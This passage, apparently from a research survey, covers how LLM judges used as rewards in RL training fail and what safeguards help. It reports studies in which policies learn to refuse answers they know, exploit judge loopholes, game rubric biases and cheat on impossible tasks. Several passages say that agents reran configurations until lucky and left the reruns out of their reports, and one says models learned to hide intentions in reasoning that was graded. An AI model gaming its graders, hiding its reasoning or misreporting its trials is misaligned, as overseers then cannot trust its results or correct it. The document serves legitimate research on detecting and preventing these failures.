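$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{A}{\rho}\right)$$

On PopQA, one of the three question sets, 83% of Llama's sampled answers were right. A judge that accepts 35% of all the answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones, even if it accepts no wrong ones. The judge's preferences determine which right answers it rejects.

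The Qwen judge tended to reject answers about states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Llama correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. It refused only 1% of the present-day capitals. Llama could still produce most of the answers it withheld. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused.

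An equally strict grader that rejected right answers at random also made Llama refuse about half of the former-state capitals, so strictness could have caused part of the loss. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance built graders that copied a judge's rejections on the training questions, then changed only those twelve verdicts. The table shows the share of unseen former-state capitals that the policy refused.

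| Policy and grader | None of the twelve rejected | Four rejected | Eight rejected | All twelve rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, strict grader | 31% | 85% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen, strict grader | 15% | 41% | 81% | 76% |
| Llama, grader as lenient as the answer key | 5% | – | – | 90% |

With the lenient grader, Llama declined only 6 to 8% of ordinary test questions in either case, but twelve rejections among the 750 verdicts raised its refusal rate on questions about the capitals of former states from 5% to 90%. Each lenient-grader figure is an average of three runs. The refusal rate on the capitals questions was at least 79% in every run with the twelve rejections and at most 13% in every run with none.

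The way GRPO compares answers probably explains why so few verdicts are enough. For example, a group of eight answers might contain seven that say "Rome" and one that says "I don't know". If the judge accepts "Rome", the average reward is 0.94 and declining scores well below it. If the judge rejects "Rome", the average is 0.06 and declining is the only answer that scores above it. The policy does not produce a capital that scores higher, so it learns to decline. The obvious feature these questions share is that the state they ask about no longer exists.

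The differences between types of question were also larger in the policies than in their judges. At the strict threshold, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of the former-state questions but only 5% of the present-day ones.

The harm extended beyond questions about capitals. When asked new questions of the form "In what country is X?", policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of the questions that Llama had answered correctly almost every time. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

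### Why the averages hid the loss

Across all new questions, policies trained with strict judges withheld a known answer on 25.5 of every 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. Compared with random rejection, the judges changed which known answers the policies withheld but hardly changed the number. A developer watching accuracy and the overall refusal rate would have seen nothing unusual.

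A natural choice of threshold is the one at which the judge accepts as many answers as are correct according to the answer key. With the Qwen judge set this way, Llama gave a third as many wrong answers to new PopQA questions as it did with the default threshold, and scored 81.0 out of 100 compared with 81.7. But it also refused to name an average of 42% of the former-state capitals it had been able to name, with individual runs ranging from 10% to 68%.

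Suppose a program selects judges by the policy's average score. Llama knew 11 former-state capitals among the 750 test questions, and refusing a question it could answer loses half a point. Refusing all 11 therefore lowers the average score by 11 × 0.5 / 750, or 0.7 points out of 100. In the lenient experiment with the twelve verdicts, the graders' average scores differed by 2.6 points, but runs with the same grader differed by up to 3.4. Because a 0.7-point drop is smaller than this variation between runs, the program could easily pick a judge that trains the policy to refuse the whole category.

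A selector that uses the average score would not always pick badly. At the strictest threshold, Llama's score with the Qwen judge dropped to 69.0, a drop any selector would detect. At the natural threshold, the OLMo judge gave the highest score of the four tested, 83.5, and Llama lost only 7% of the capitals. But the average contains so little information about the capitals that a selector can't rely on a high score to mean that few were lost.

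The evidence comes from short factual questions, and a fairly strong KL penalty kept the policies close to their starting point. Yue and Vance also checked whether judges' errors on harmless and harmful open-ended requests clustered by category. The judges' rejections did not concentrate in any category, so Yue and Vance trained no policies on these requests. It therefore remains unknown whether a judge's blind spots spread to the model in ordinary chat training.

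### Juries that share a blind spot

Like an ensemble of reward models, a jury of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers. The vote was better than any single member at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers about former states, and the policies refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about the capitals.

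A jury might help indirectly, because a more accurate grader doesn't need such a strict threshold. When the researchers loosened the jury's vote until it accepted as many wrong answers as a single judge at a moderate threshold, the jury rejected two to four of the twelve answers, while single judges rejected four to eight. They did not train a policy with this looser jury.

The variance formula for reward model ensembles also gives the number of independent judges that *J* correlated ones are worth:

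$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could raise this to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when they all agree. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of a jury did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven test sets.

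Judges also accept many of the same wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 policies on school mathematics using a judge that had no reference answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the policies' true accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict jury drawn from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting wrong answers, and training against the jury did not solve the problem.

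With Sonnet, a much stronger judge, neither policy refused any capital it had known. Yue and Vance also found a cheaper method that uses no judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy and rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, policies trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and they refused 9 to 11% of the capitals. The method did 3.4 points worse for Qwen on one question set because Qwen often repeated the same wrong answer. Finding the right cut-off therefore takes some labelled questions. The method also works only when a program can tell whether two answers match.

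### Which wrong acceptance a policy exploits first

Some judges accept responses that contain no solution at all, such as a bare assertion that the answer is correct. A response like this works on any question, so it can spread through the policy's answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which of these flaws a policy will exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

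$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times \mathrm{FPR}$$

The expected number of times the pattern is rewarded per training step is *N* × *p* × FPR, where *N* is the number of answers in the step, *p* is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

One run had 256 answers per step and two planted patterns:

- Pattern A made up 2.13% of the policy's answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. Its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3.
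- Pattern B made up 0.59% of the answers, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. Its exposure was 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4.

The policy exploited flaw A first, after 60 steps, and A earned rewards more than twice as often as B. Testing the judge alone would identify B as the worse flaw.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges and watched for 14 known patterns. The untrained policy produced these patterns only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, so the team planted them in the fine-tuning data at different rates. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, the one with the highest false-positive rate in only 6, and the one the policy produced most often in 2. In six further runs, the team planted two patterns chosen so that exposure and one of its factors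 gave different predictions. The team recorded its predictions in advance, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate alone when predicting whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the runs with the four main judges, ranking patterns by exposure put an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for ranking by the false-positive rate.

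In one comparison, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading guide to whether policies would exploit it. A small DeepSeek model had a balanced accuracy of 93.3%, and a version fine-tuned for checking answers reached 97.9%. On hard problems, however, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. The fine-tuned judge was better at assessing real attempts, but it accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

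A judge's accuracy still seems to matter, however. Across 12 judge-policy pairs, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.69 between how well a judge separates right from wrong answers and how much it is exploited. The 95% interval is wide (−0.94 to −0.14), but the result suggests that better judges reduce exploitation, even if they don't prevent it.

Difficult prompts made exploitation much more likely. In the main runs it occurred only on hard problems, because GRPO gives an accepted answer more weight when the judge rejects the rest of its group. In a group of eight with a share *q* of answers accepted, the advantage of an accepted answer is

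$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This value is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers, roughly the rate for hard problems, and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, roughly the rate for easy ones. Developers who choose hard problems because the model has more to learn from them also strengthen the incentive to exploit the judge's flaws.

Blocking a known flaw delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, the team added a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first in earlier training. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

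Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, the policy later began exploiting another pattern that the judge accepted more readily. The evidence comes from one small policy, and planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. Without planting, the exposures would have been below 0.03, while every pattern the policy exploited in the main runs had an exposure of at least 1.92. In the three runs without planted patterns, the policy did not exploit any pattern within 300 steps. Larger models may produce such patterns more often, or exploit ones outside the list of 14.

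### Why some errors stall training and others ruin it

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an exact arithmetic checker to see what happens after a policy finds one. The result depended on whether the rewarded habit usually accompanied good answers. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the policy added the word and kept reasoning properly, so its accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse. When the checker accepted "python" instead, accuracy collapsed almost completely, as described earlier, because the policy began writing code-like text with made-up results.

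A checker with a lower error rate could even do more harm. A checker that accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the true value caused a plateau. Accepting them on only one side rewarded fewer wrong answers at first but did more damage, probably by pushing the policy towards estimates that were always too high or always too low.

Wrongly rejecting right answers usually only delayed learning. In the arithmetic test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, but the Qwen policy could change the form of its answers until they were accepted, and it learned to answer in Chinese. In the trivia test, the policy stopped giving the right capitals, because the judge was unlikely to accept a rewording of "Rome" and "I don't know" reliably earned half a point.

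### How policies game a rubric

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the score that an LLM judge with a rubric gives an answer *y* as

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

where *B* is the judge's bias and ε is random noise. Gaming occurs when training raises *B* while the true reward stalls or falls. Neither term is visible in practice, so the team built a judge with a known bias. One LLM judge scored the answer against the rubric, and a second added half a point if it detected a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format.

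They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and health questions with each of the four biases. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. The table shows when the exploitation began, alongside an odds ratio measured over the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer had the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did.

| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
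|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that accompanied good answers generally became common sooner. A likely reason is that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, until it appears often enough to receive the bonus regularly. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly. Once gaming had begun, it grew quickly for every feature except the format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly.

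Wang and colleagues found that self-praise did the most damage. The policy's score on a health benchmark fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training with the unbiased judge raised it to 47.4. But on Arena-Hard, where another LLM judge compares answers, some policies that had learned to game their judge scored higher than the one trained without the added bias. A selector that used Arena-Hard could have chosen them.

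Ordinary judges produce similar effects without any planted bias. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. Before training, 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical criteria were wrong acceptances. Among criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous check, the share rejected by the whole panel rose from 39% to 65% over training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Many of the errors involved answers that met only part of a criterion, or implied something they were supposed to state.

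A better judge cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is a plausible explanation for the long answers, though the results come from single training runs and the panel also consists of LLM judges.

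### Testing a judge on the policy's own answers

As with reward models, developers can look for many of these errors before training by testing each candidate judge on the starting policy's answers, one kind of question at a time. They should count wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately, at the exact threshold planned for training. When trained with the Qwen judge, Llama lost none of the former-state capitals at the judge's default threshold and 98% at its strictest.

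A developer can find likely wrong rejections without labels. Yue and Vance looked at answers that the untrained policy gave at least 31 times out of 32, and about 90% of these were right. The strict judges rejected 39 to 46% of these answers overall, but 75% of the ones about former states. A developer who saw that gap would have had a reason to change the threshold or the judge.

The check works only if the categories are fine enough. Among ten broad kinds of PopQA question, capitals had the lowest rejection rate, 18%, because most of the training questions concerned familiar countries. That overall rate obscured the result for former states. The rejection counts were also much less informative at lenient thresholds. With Llama, their rank correlation with later refusals was 0.65 at the strictest threshold and 0.14 at the more natural one. It is therefore useful to read the rejected answers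 for shared features as well as count them.

For wrong acceptances, the developer can measure how often the policy produces each known pattern and how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers per test, about 5% as many as in one training run. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 answers has an exposure of at most about 0.2, far below the level at which exploitation began in their runs. These measurements cover only patterns that someone has thought to look for.

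Measurements of a judge's errors also go out of date as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend taking them on the policy's own answers at both the start and the end of training. They cite a judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones.

An automatic selector can require every judge to meet a limit on each category count, then rank the judges that pass by their average performance. If it included the counts in the average instead, a loss as small as the one on former-state capitals would again go unnoticed.

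## What would make automated choices trustworthy?

A team that lets software choose a configuration should be able to show that the result is better by a measure the search could not influence. The improvement should hold on every kind of prompt that matters and recur when the team repeats the training. Most safeguards that could establish this come from statistics and machine learning competitions, and no published study appears to have combined them in an RLHF search.

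### How a test set wears out

The basic safeguard is a set of human judgments that neither training nor the search has used. The first estimate from this set is fair, but each score the search receives reveals something about the hidden labels, which the search can use to propose its next candidate.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates the problem with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers to a test with hidden labels, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The remaining submissions match the labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 labels and 500 random submissions, the combined answers score about 58% by a normal approximation, although they would still score 50% on new questions. In April 2026, Anthropic's agents used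 a cruder version, changing one prediction at a time to discover the labels.

A counting argument in Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, gives a limit on the damage. After *k* yes-or-no answers from the test, a search can have arrived at no more than 2ᵏ different final choices. With *n* labels, the chance that the final choice's test score is wrong by more than ε is then at most

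$$2^{k}\cdot 2e^{-2\varepsilon^{2}n}$$

For 1,800 labels and an error of five points, this limit is 0.02% if the search never used the test, and about 6% if it used eight yes-or-no answers from the test. A score reported to three decimal places can provide as much information as ten such answers.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, Thresholdout, limits this information. The search can use its own labels freely but can access the held-out ones only through a program. If a candidate scores about the same on both sets, the program only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The number of safe queries grows exponentially with the number of held-out labels, provided that the number of overfitted candidates stays within a limit that grows with the square of the number of labels. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) objects that an unrestricted search may propose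 so many overfitted candidates that it soon reaches this limit.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder releases a new score only if the candidate beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best score. One version sets the margin at *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new candidate and the previous best, and *n* is the number of labels. With 1,000 labels and candidates that differ on 20% of items, the margin is 1.4 points. If the best judge so far scored 70%, the Ladder would report 70% for a new judge that scored 71%, but 72% for one that scored 72%.

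On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Its protection against overfitting therefore did little to distort the ranking, though that contest had little overfitting to prevent. The method is weaker against a participant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team running many agents in parallel should therefore treat them as one participant.

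Both methods suit searches over judges and reward models, which can all grade the same labelled answers. They save less labelling when the candidates are policies, because each policy writes new answers that people have to judge. Neither method corrects a bias that the human labellers share.

### How many labels a comparison needs

Suppose two judges agree with people on 70% and 73% of items, and on 20% of items only one of them matches the human label. The better judge is then right alone on 11.5% of items and the other on 8.5%. Scoring these items +1 and −1, and all others 0, gives an average of 0.03 and a variance of 0.20 − 0.03² = 0.199. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs

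$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.199}{0.03^2}\approx 1{,}700$$

shared labels. If each judge graded different items, the team would need about 3,500 labels per judge, or 7,000 in all. Blum and Hardt recommend paired tests for the same reason, since competing entries tend to fail on the same items. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points instead of three takes about 7,000 shared labels, and comparing one winner with 14 rivals at a suitably stricter significance level takes about 3,100.

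Large effects can be detected with far fewer judgments. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an annotator compared a trained policy with its base model on 100 reserved questions, without knowing which was which. The annotator preferred the trained policy on 72 and the base model on six. A hundred judgments can be enough to confirm that training helped, but they are too few to tell which of two good judges is better.

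### When a judge can stand in for people

Every new policy needs fresh judgments, so most teams have an LLM judge make the bulk of them. Wang and colleagues say dense human feedback throughout training is infeasible, so two of them instead checked their unbiased judge by hand at 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps. The judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

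Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a more formal way to decide whether an LLM can replace human labellers. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside one person at a time and compares how well that person and the LLM agree with the others on each item. The LLM beats the person if a statistical test supports

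$$\rho_{\text{LLM}}>\rho_{\text{person}}-\varepsilon$$

where each ρ is the share of items on which that party does at least as well as the other. The allowance ε reflects the LLM's lower cost, and Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for replacing experts and 0.1 for replacing crowd-workers. An LLM passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose a doctor does better than the LLM on 20 of 100 items, the LLM does better on 15, and they tie on 65. The doctor's lead is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.06. The LLM comfortably counts as beating this doctor at ε = 0.2, but not at ε = 0.1. A judge can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the allowance is largest when those people are experts.

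Nine of the ten datasets had at least one LLM that passed. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot conversations, which is the task closest to RLHF. Results also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, every LLM passed on colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. It measures whether agreement among three people drops when an LLM replaces one of them. LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. About 100 items were often enough for the test. On an image dataset with known answers, the test passed eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

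The test is unreliable when people barely agree with each other. A judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test when agreement is below 0.2, and most of their datasets that record preferences between generated outputs fell below that level.

A judge can also reduce the number of human labels a team needs. The judge grades many answers, people grade a few of the same ones, and the team subtracts the judge's average error. If the judge's grades have correlation ρ with the human ones, each human label provides as much information as up to 1/(1 − ρ²) labels would without the judge. That factor is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 2 at 0.7. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the factor cannot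 exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. In the paper's experiments, it exceeded two only when strong judges graded much weaker models. Developers of small policies may therefore see larger gains, but a laboratory grading its newest model probably won't.

Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge's high agreement with people doesn't guarantee that it ranks models correctly. A judge that matches people on 85% of items could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so in the worst case it could rank two models in the wrong order even when they are up to 30 points apart.

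### Testing a reward while it trains a policy

All of these tests use existing answers, whereas training produces new ones. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing safeguards during training. Its main judge, Jev, is a commercial product that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. If only the uncertain cases go to a stronger judge, harmful answers that Jev confidently passes go unchecked. On human-labelled answers, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one.

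The protocol fixes the question put to the judge, Jev, and its confidence threshold before training, then measures the direction of Jev's errors on labelled answers. During training, two other judges with no role in the reward track how much harm Jev confidently approves. A reward passes if this amount clearly falls and fails if it clearly rises. If the result is unclear, people audit a sample of answers.

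With Jev's probability as the reward, confidently passed harm fell in all 11 runs, clearly in seven. When the team rounded the same probability to 0 or 1, confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs. Yet in those two runs, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. A program that selected rewards by their HarmBench results would have accepted the rounded reward, which the protocol rejected.

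Using two outside judges also mattered, because they disagreed when an open classifier called WildGuard supplied the reward. The main judge detected no change, but the other found that the share of answers to harmful prompts that were harmful yet confidently passed had doubled in one of two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

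The outside judges also made mistakes. In an audit of 200 answers, people marked as harmful only 13.3% of the confidently passed answers that the main outside judge had flagged. The two annotators often disagreed, and they never both called a confidently passed answer harmful. Stronger judges were no substitute for human review, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol caught only one of the ten confidently passed answers with a final human label of harmful.

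The checks cost little. Judge calls for one training run came to about $2, and rescoring all 4,324 labelled answers after Jev's maker released a new version cost 14 cents. The old threshold of 0.93 still met the accuracy rule, so Lee and colleagues kept it. Choosing the threshold again would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two items. However, they had fixed only the threshold rule in advance and based their other criteria on the results, so the protocol still needs a test on new runs.

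*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) goes further and compares a policy trained on the reward under audit with one trained on the true reward. This comparison is possible only in experiments where the true reward is already known.

### Repeated runs, hard limits and separate categories

Lee and colleagues trained each configuration twice, changing only the random seed. With Jev's probability as the reward, attacks on the final Llama policies succeeded 4.0% of the time in one run and 15.3% in the other. With a second judge added for uncertain cases, attacks on the final Qwen policies succeeded 6.0% and 23.7% of the time, compared with 24.0% before training. A search that ran each configuration once could have ranked these rewards in almost any order.

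If results vary between seeds with standard deviation *s*, detecting a difference δ between two configurations takes about 2 × 2.8² × *s*²/δ² runs of each. For *s* = 1.5 points and δ = 3 points, that is four runs of each. Extra test labels don't reduce this number, because they only make the score of a given policy more precise, and another run could still score differently. A team that will release one finished policy and never retrain it can use fewer seeds, as long as it tests that exact policy.

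When a selection score adds all its measures together, a gain on one can offset a loss on another. In one of Lee and colleagues' Qwen runs, the success rate of attacks fell from 24.0% to 4.7%, but refusals on a test of excessive caution rose from 17.9% to 76.9%. A score that gave safety four times the weight of over-refusal would still improve, whereas a hard limit on refusals would rule out the change.

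A team needs enough human labels to enforce a hard limit on serious errors. If people find at most one serious error in 300 answers, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. Allowing no errors is stricter but can reject policies that rarely make them. With 300 answers in each of six categories, a policy with a true error rate of only 0.1% would fail that test 83% of the time. Allowing one error per category reduces the failure rate to 20%.

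Limits work best when each category has its own, because an average can hide a failure in one category, as it did with the capitals of former states. In Lee and colleagues' study, the rounded reward raised confidently passed harm by 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental-health prompts, and by 1.1 and 1.2 points elsewhere. They found this split after seeing the results, and scores from their second outside judge showed no clear change on the health prompts. Teams should list their categories beforehand, since ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

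### Stopping rules and a record of every trial

A stopping rule ends a run when the policy drifts too far or a separate score falls, and that score needs to be independent of the reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, checked its policy every five steps on prompts outside the training set and released the checkpoint from iteration 29. But a reward model also scored those checks, so they could not reveal answers that such a model overrates.

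The team should write the stopping rule before the run, for example "stop after two consecutive falls", because otherwise they can dismiss a fall as noise and continue. Picking the best of 30 checkpoints is also selection, so the final human test has to come afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' runs, checkpoints from the same run often differed more than the rewards did. The search also needs a fixed number of trials. Without one, an agent can rerun a configuration until it gets lucky, as both models did in Epoch AI's test.

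A complete record of the trials makes such reruns visible. The training software, not the agent, should write it, because agents have left reruns out of their own reports. Dwork and colleagues note that correcting for multiple candidates is easy when the full list is known and was fixed without looking at the test data. The record takes almost no effort to keep, but it helps only if someone examines it.

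### Which changes need a person's approval

One way to limit an automatic search is to let it tune settings freely but require a person to approve any change to the reward. This is reasonable because changing the reward changes the goal of training. Reward changes are also less frequent than settings changes, so people have time to review them.

The main objection is that the line is hard to draw, because settings such as β and a judge's threshold also affect what the policy learns to do. When Lee and colleagues rounded the judge's probabilities, the effect on harm reversed, even though they had changed neither the judge nor its question.

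People are also unreliable reviewers. OpenAI's staff approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update because its scores looked good, and someone reviewing dozens of requests would probably be less careful. Waiting for approval also slows down methods such as *EvoRS*, which considers changes to its criteria every five training steps.

A more workable rule would classify changes by their effect on rewards, not by their names. The software could rescore a fixed sample of answers before and after each change. Unless every reward shifts by the same constant, a person would have to approve the change. Changes to thresholds, penalties, rubrics and judge versions would then count as reward changes, while changes to learning rates and batch sizes would not. The test would miss changes to β, so people should set its permitted range and a cap on drift. For methods that revise their rewards constantly, people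 could approve the range of permitted revisions. No study appears to have tested such a rule, and a fixed sample would miss changes that affect only answers the policy has yet to write.

### What laboratories have disclosed

Some of Anthropic's recent documents describe checks on training signals. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, covers the evaluation of training environments, the monitoring of training data and attempts to defeat that monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them, and kept some paused until people could review them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security,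 reliability and privacy work.

Requiring approval for changes would not have caught some known errors, because nobody had proposed a change. Anthropic disclosed that a technical fault had exposed about 8% of its models' written reasoning to the reward function. A reward that depends on the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions there. The fault affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI found a similar problem by scanning its past training runs with an automated system, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Both cases support keeping detailed records and automatically checking what text the reward function receives.

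Final checks can also miss misalignment. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of the severe misalignment behind a series of cybersecurity incidents. In a related experiment, the company trained a Claude model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on 97% of impossible tasks, yet its automated alignment grade improved slightly, as the commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems* points out.

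No laboratory appears to have published a rule for approving rewards that software has chosen, or the results of a sealed human test of one. The evidence for the individual safeguards is uneven:

| Safeguard | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| Outside judges and human audits during training | Reinforcement learning, by Lee and colleagues, on two small policies |
| Repeated seeds | Reinforcement learning, where results often vary widely |
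| Cap on drift | Single RLHF runs, but not a search that could change the cap |
| Stopping when an independent score falls | Simulated RLHF, with a large reward model in place of people |
| Limits for each category | Losses within categories are well documented, but the limits are untested |
| Reusable holdout and Ladder | Synthetic data and a Kaggle contest |
| Tests for replacing human labellers | Fixed sets of labelled items |
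| Record of every trial | Borrowed from general statistical practice |
| Human approval of reward changes | Anthropic reviews some environments by hand, without a published test of the benefit |

### A worked case: choosing a reward for a medical assistant

Suppose a team has to choose among 15 configurations, which combine five reward models with three values of β. It can tune the learning rate beforehand with a tool such as AutoPipe. Before any training, doctors and developers agree on six categories of prompt, including urgent symptoms, medication and mental health. They also cap drift, limit serious errors to one per 300 answers in each category, and seal away 1,800 unused prompts.

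1. **Screening.** Three doctors compare 300 pairs of the starting policy's answers, 50 pairs from each category. The team drops any reward model that does badly in a category or readily accepts patterns that the policy could exploit. The same labels show whether an LLM judge from a different model family can stand in for a doctor. Fifty pairs is the bottom of the recommended range, so doctors take over the grading in any category where the judge fails. Suppose three reward models survive.
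2. **Search.** Software trains one policy for each of the nine remaining configurations and discards any that exceeds the drift cap. For each reward model, it keeps the β that the independent judge scores highest. Training reward plays no part in this, because it tends to favour weak penalties. Neighbouring values of β usually give similar policies, so one run each is enough here.
3. **Repetition.** The software takes the two best reward models and trains four new policies with each. It leaves out the earlier runs, whose scores benefited from selection.
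4. **Human decision.** A doctor and a developer who did not run the search examine the results by category, the spread between seeds, the full record and a sample of answers. They choose one reward, or neither, and name the exact policy to test.
5. **Sealed test.** Doctors compare that policy's answers with the current assistant's on the 1,800 prompts and mark serious errors. The new policy has to win overall and stay within the limit in every category.

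The budget assumes 20 GPU-hours per run at $2.79 an hour, and three minutes per judgment at $100 an hour. It leaves out the small cost of the LLM judge.

| Step | Training runs | Doctors' judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 0 | 900 | $4,500 |
| Search | 9 | 0 | $500 |
| Repetition | 8 | 0 | $450 |
| Sealed test | 0 | 1,800 | $9,000 |
| Total | 17 | 2,700 | $14,450 |

Doctors' time makes up 93% of the cost, so training fewer policies would save little. The sealed test has an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 53.3% for the new policy. Cutting the test to 300 prompts would save $7,500, but the true preference would then have to be about 58% for the same chance of detection. The 50 answers per category would also be too few to show an error rate below 2%.

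If the policy fails, the team can test the runner-up once on the same prompts, but only if it planned to do so in advance and halved the significance level for both tests. If the team instead adjusts the reward in response to the failures, those prompts become part of the search, and it needs 1,800 new ones for the next test.
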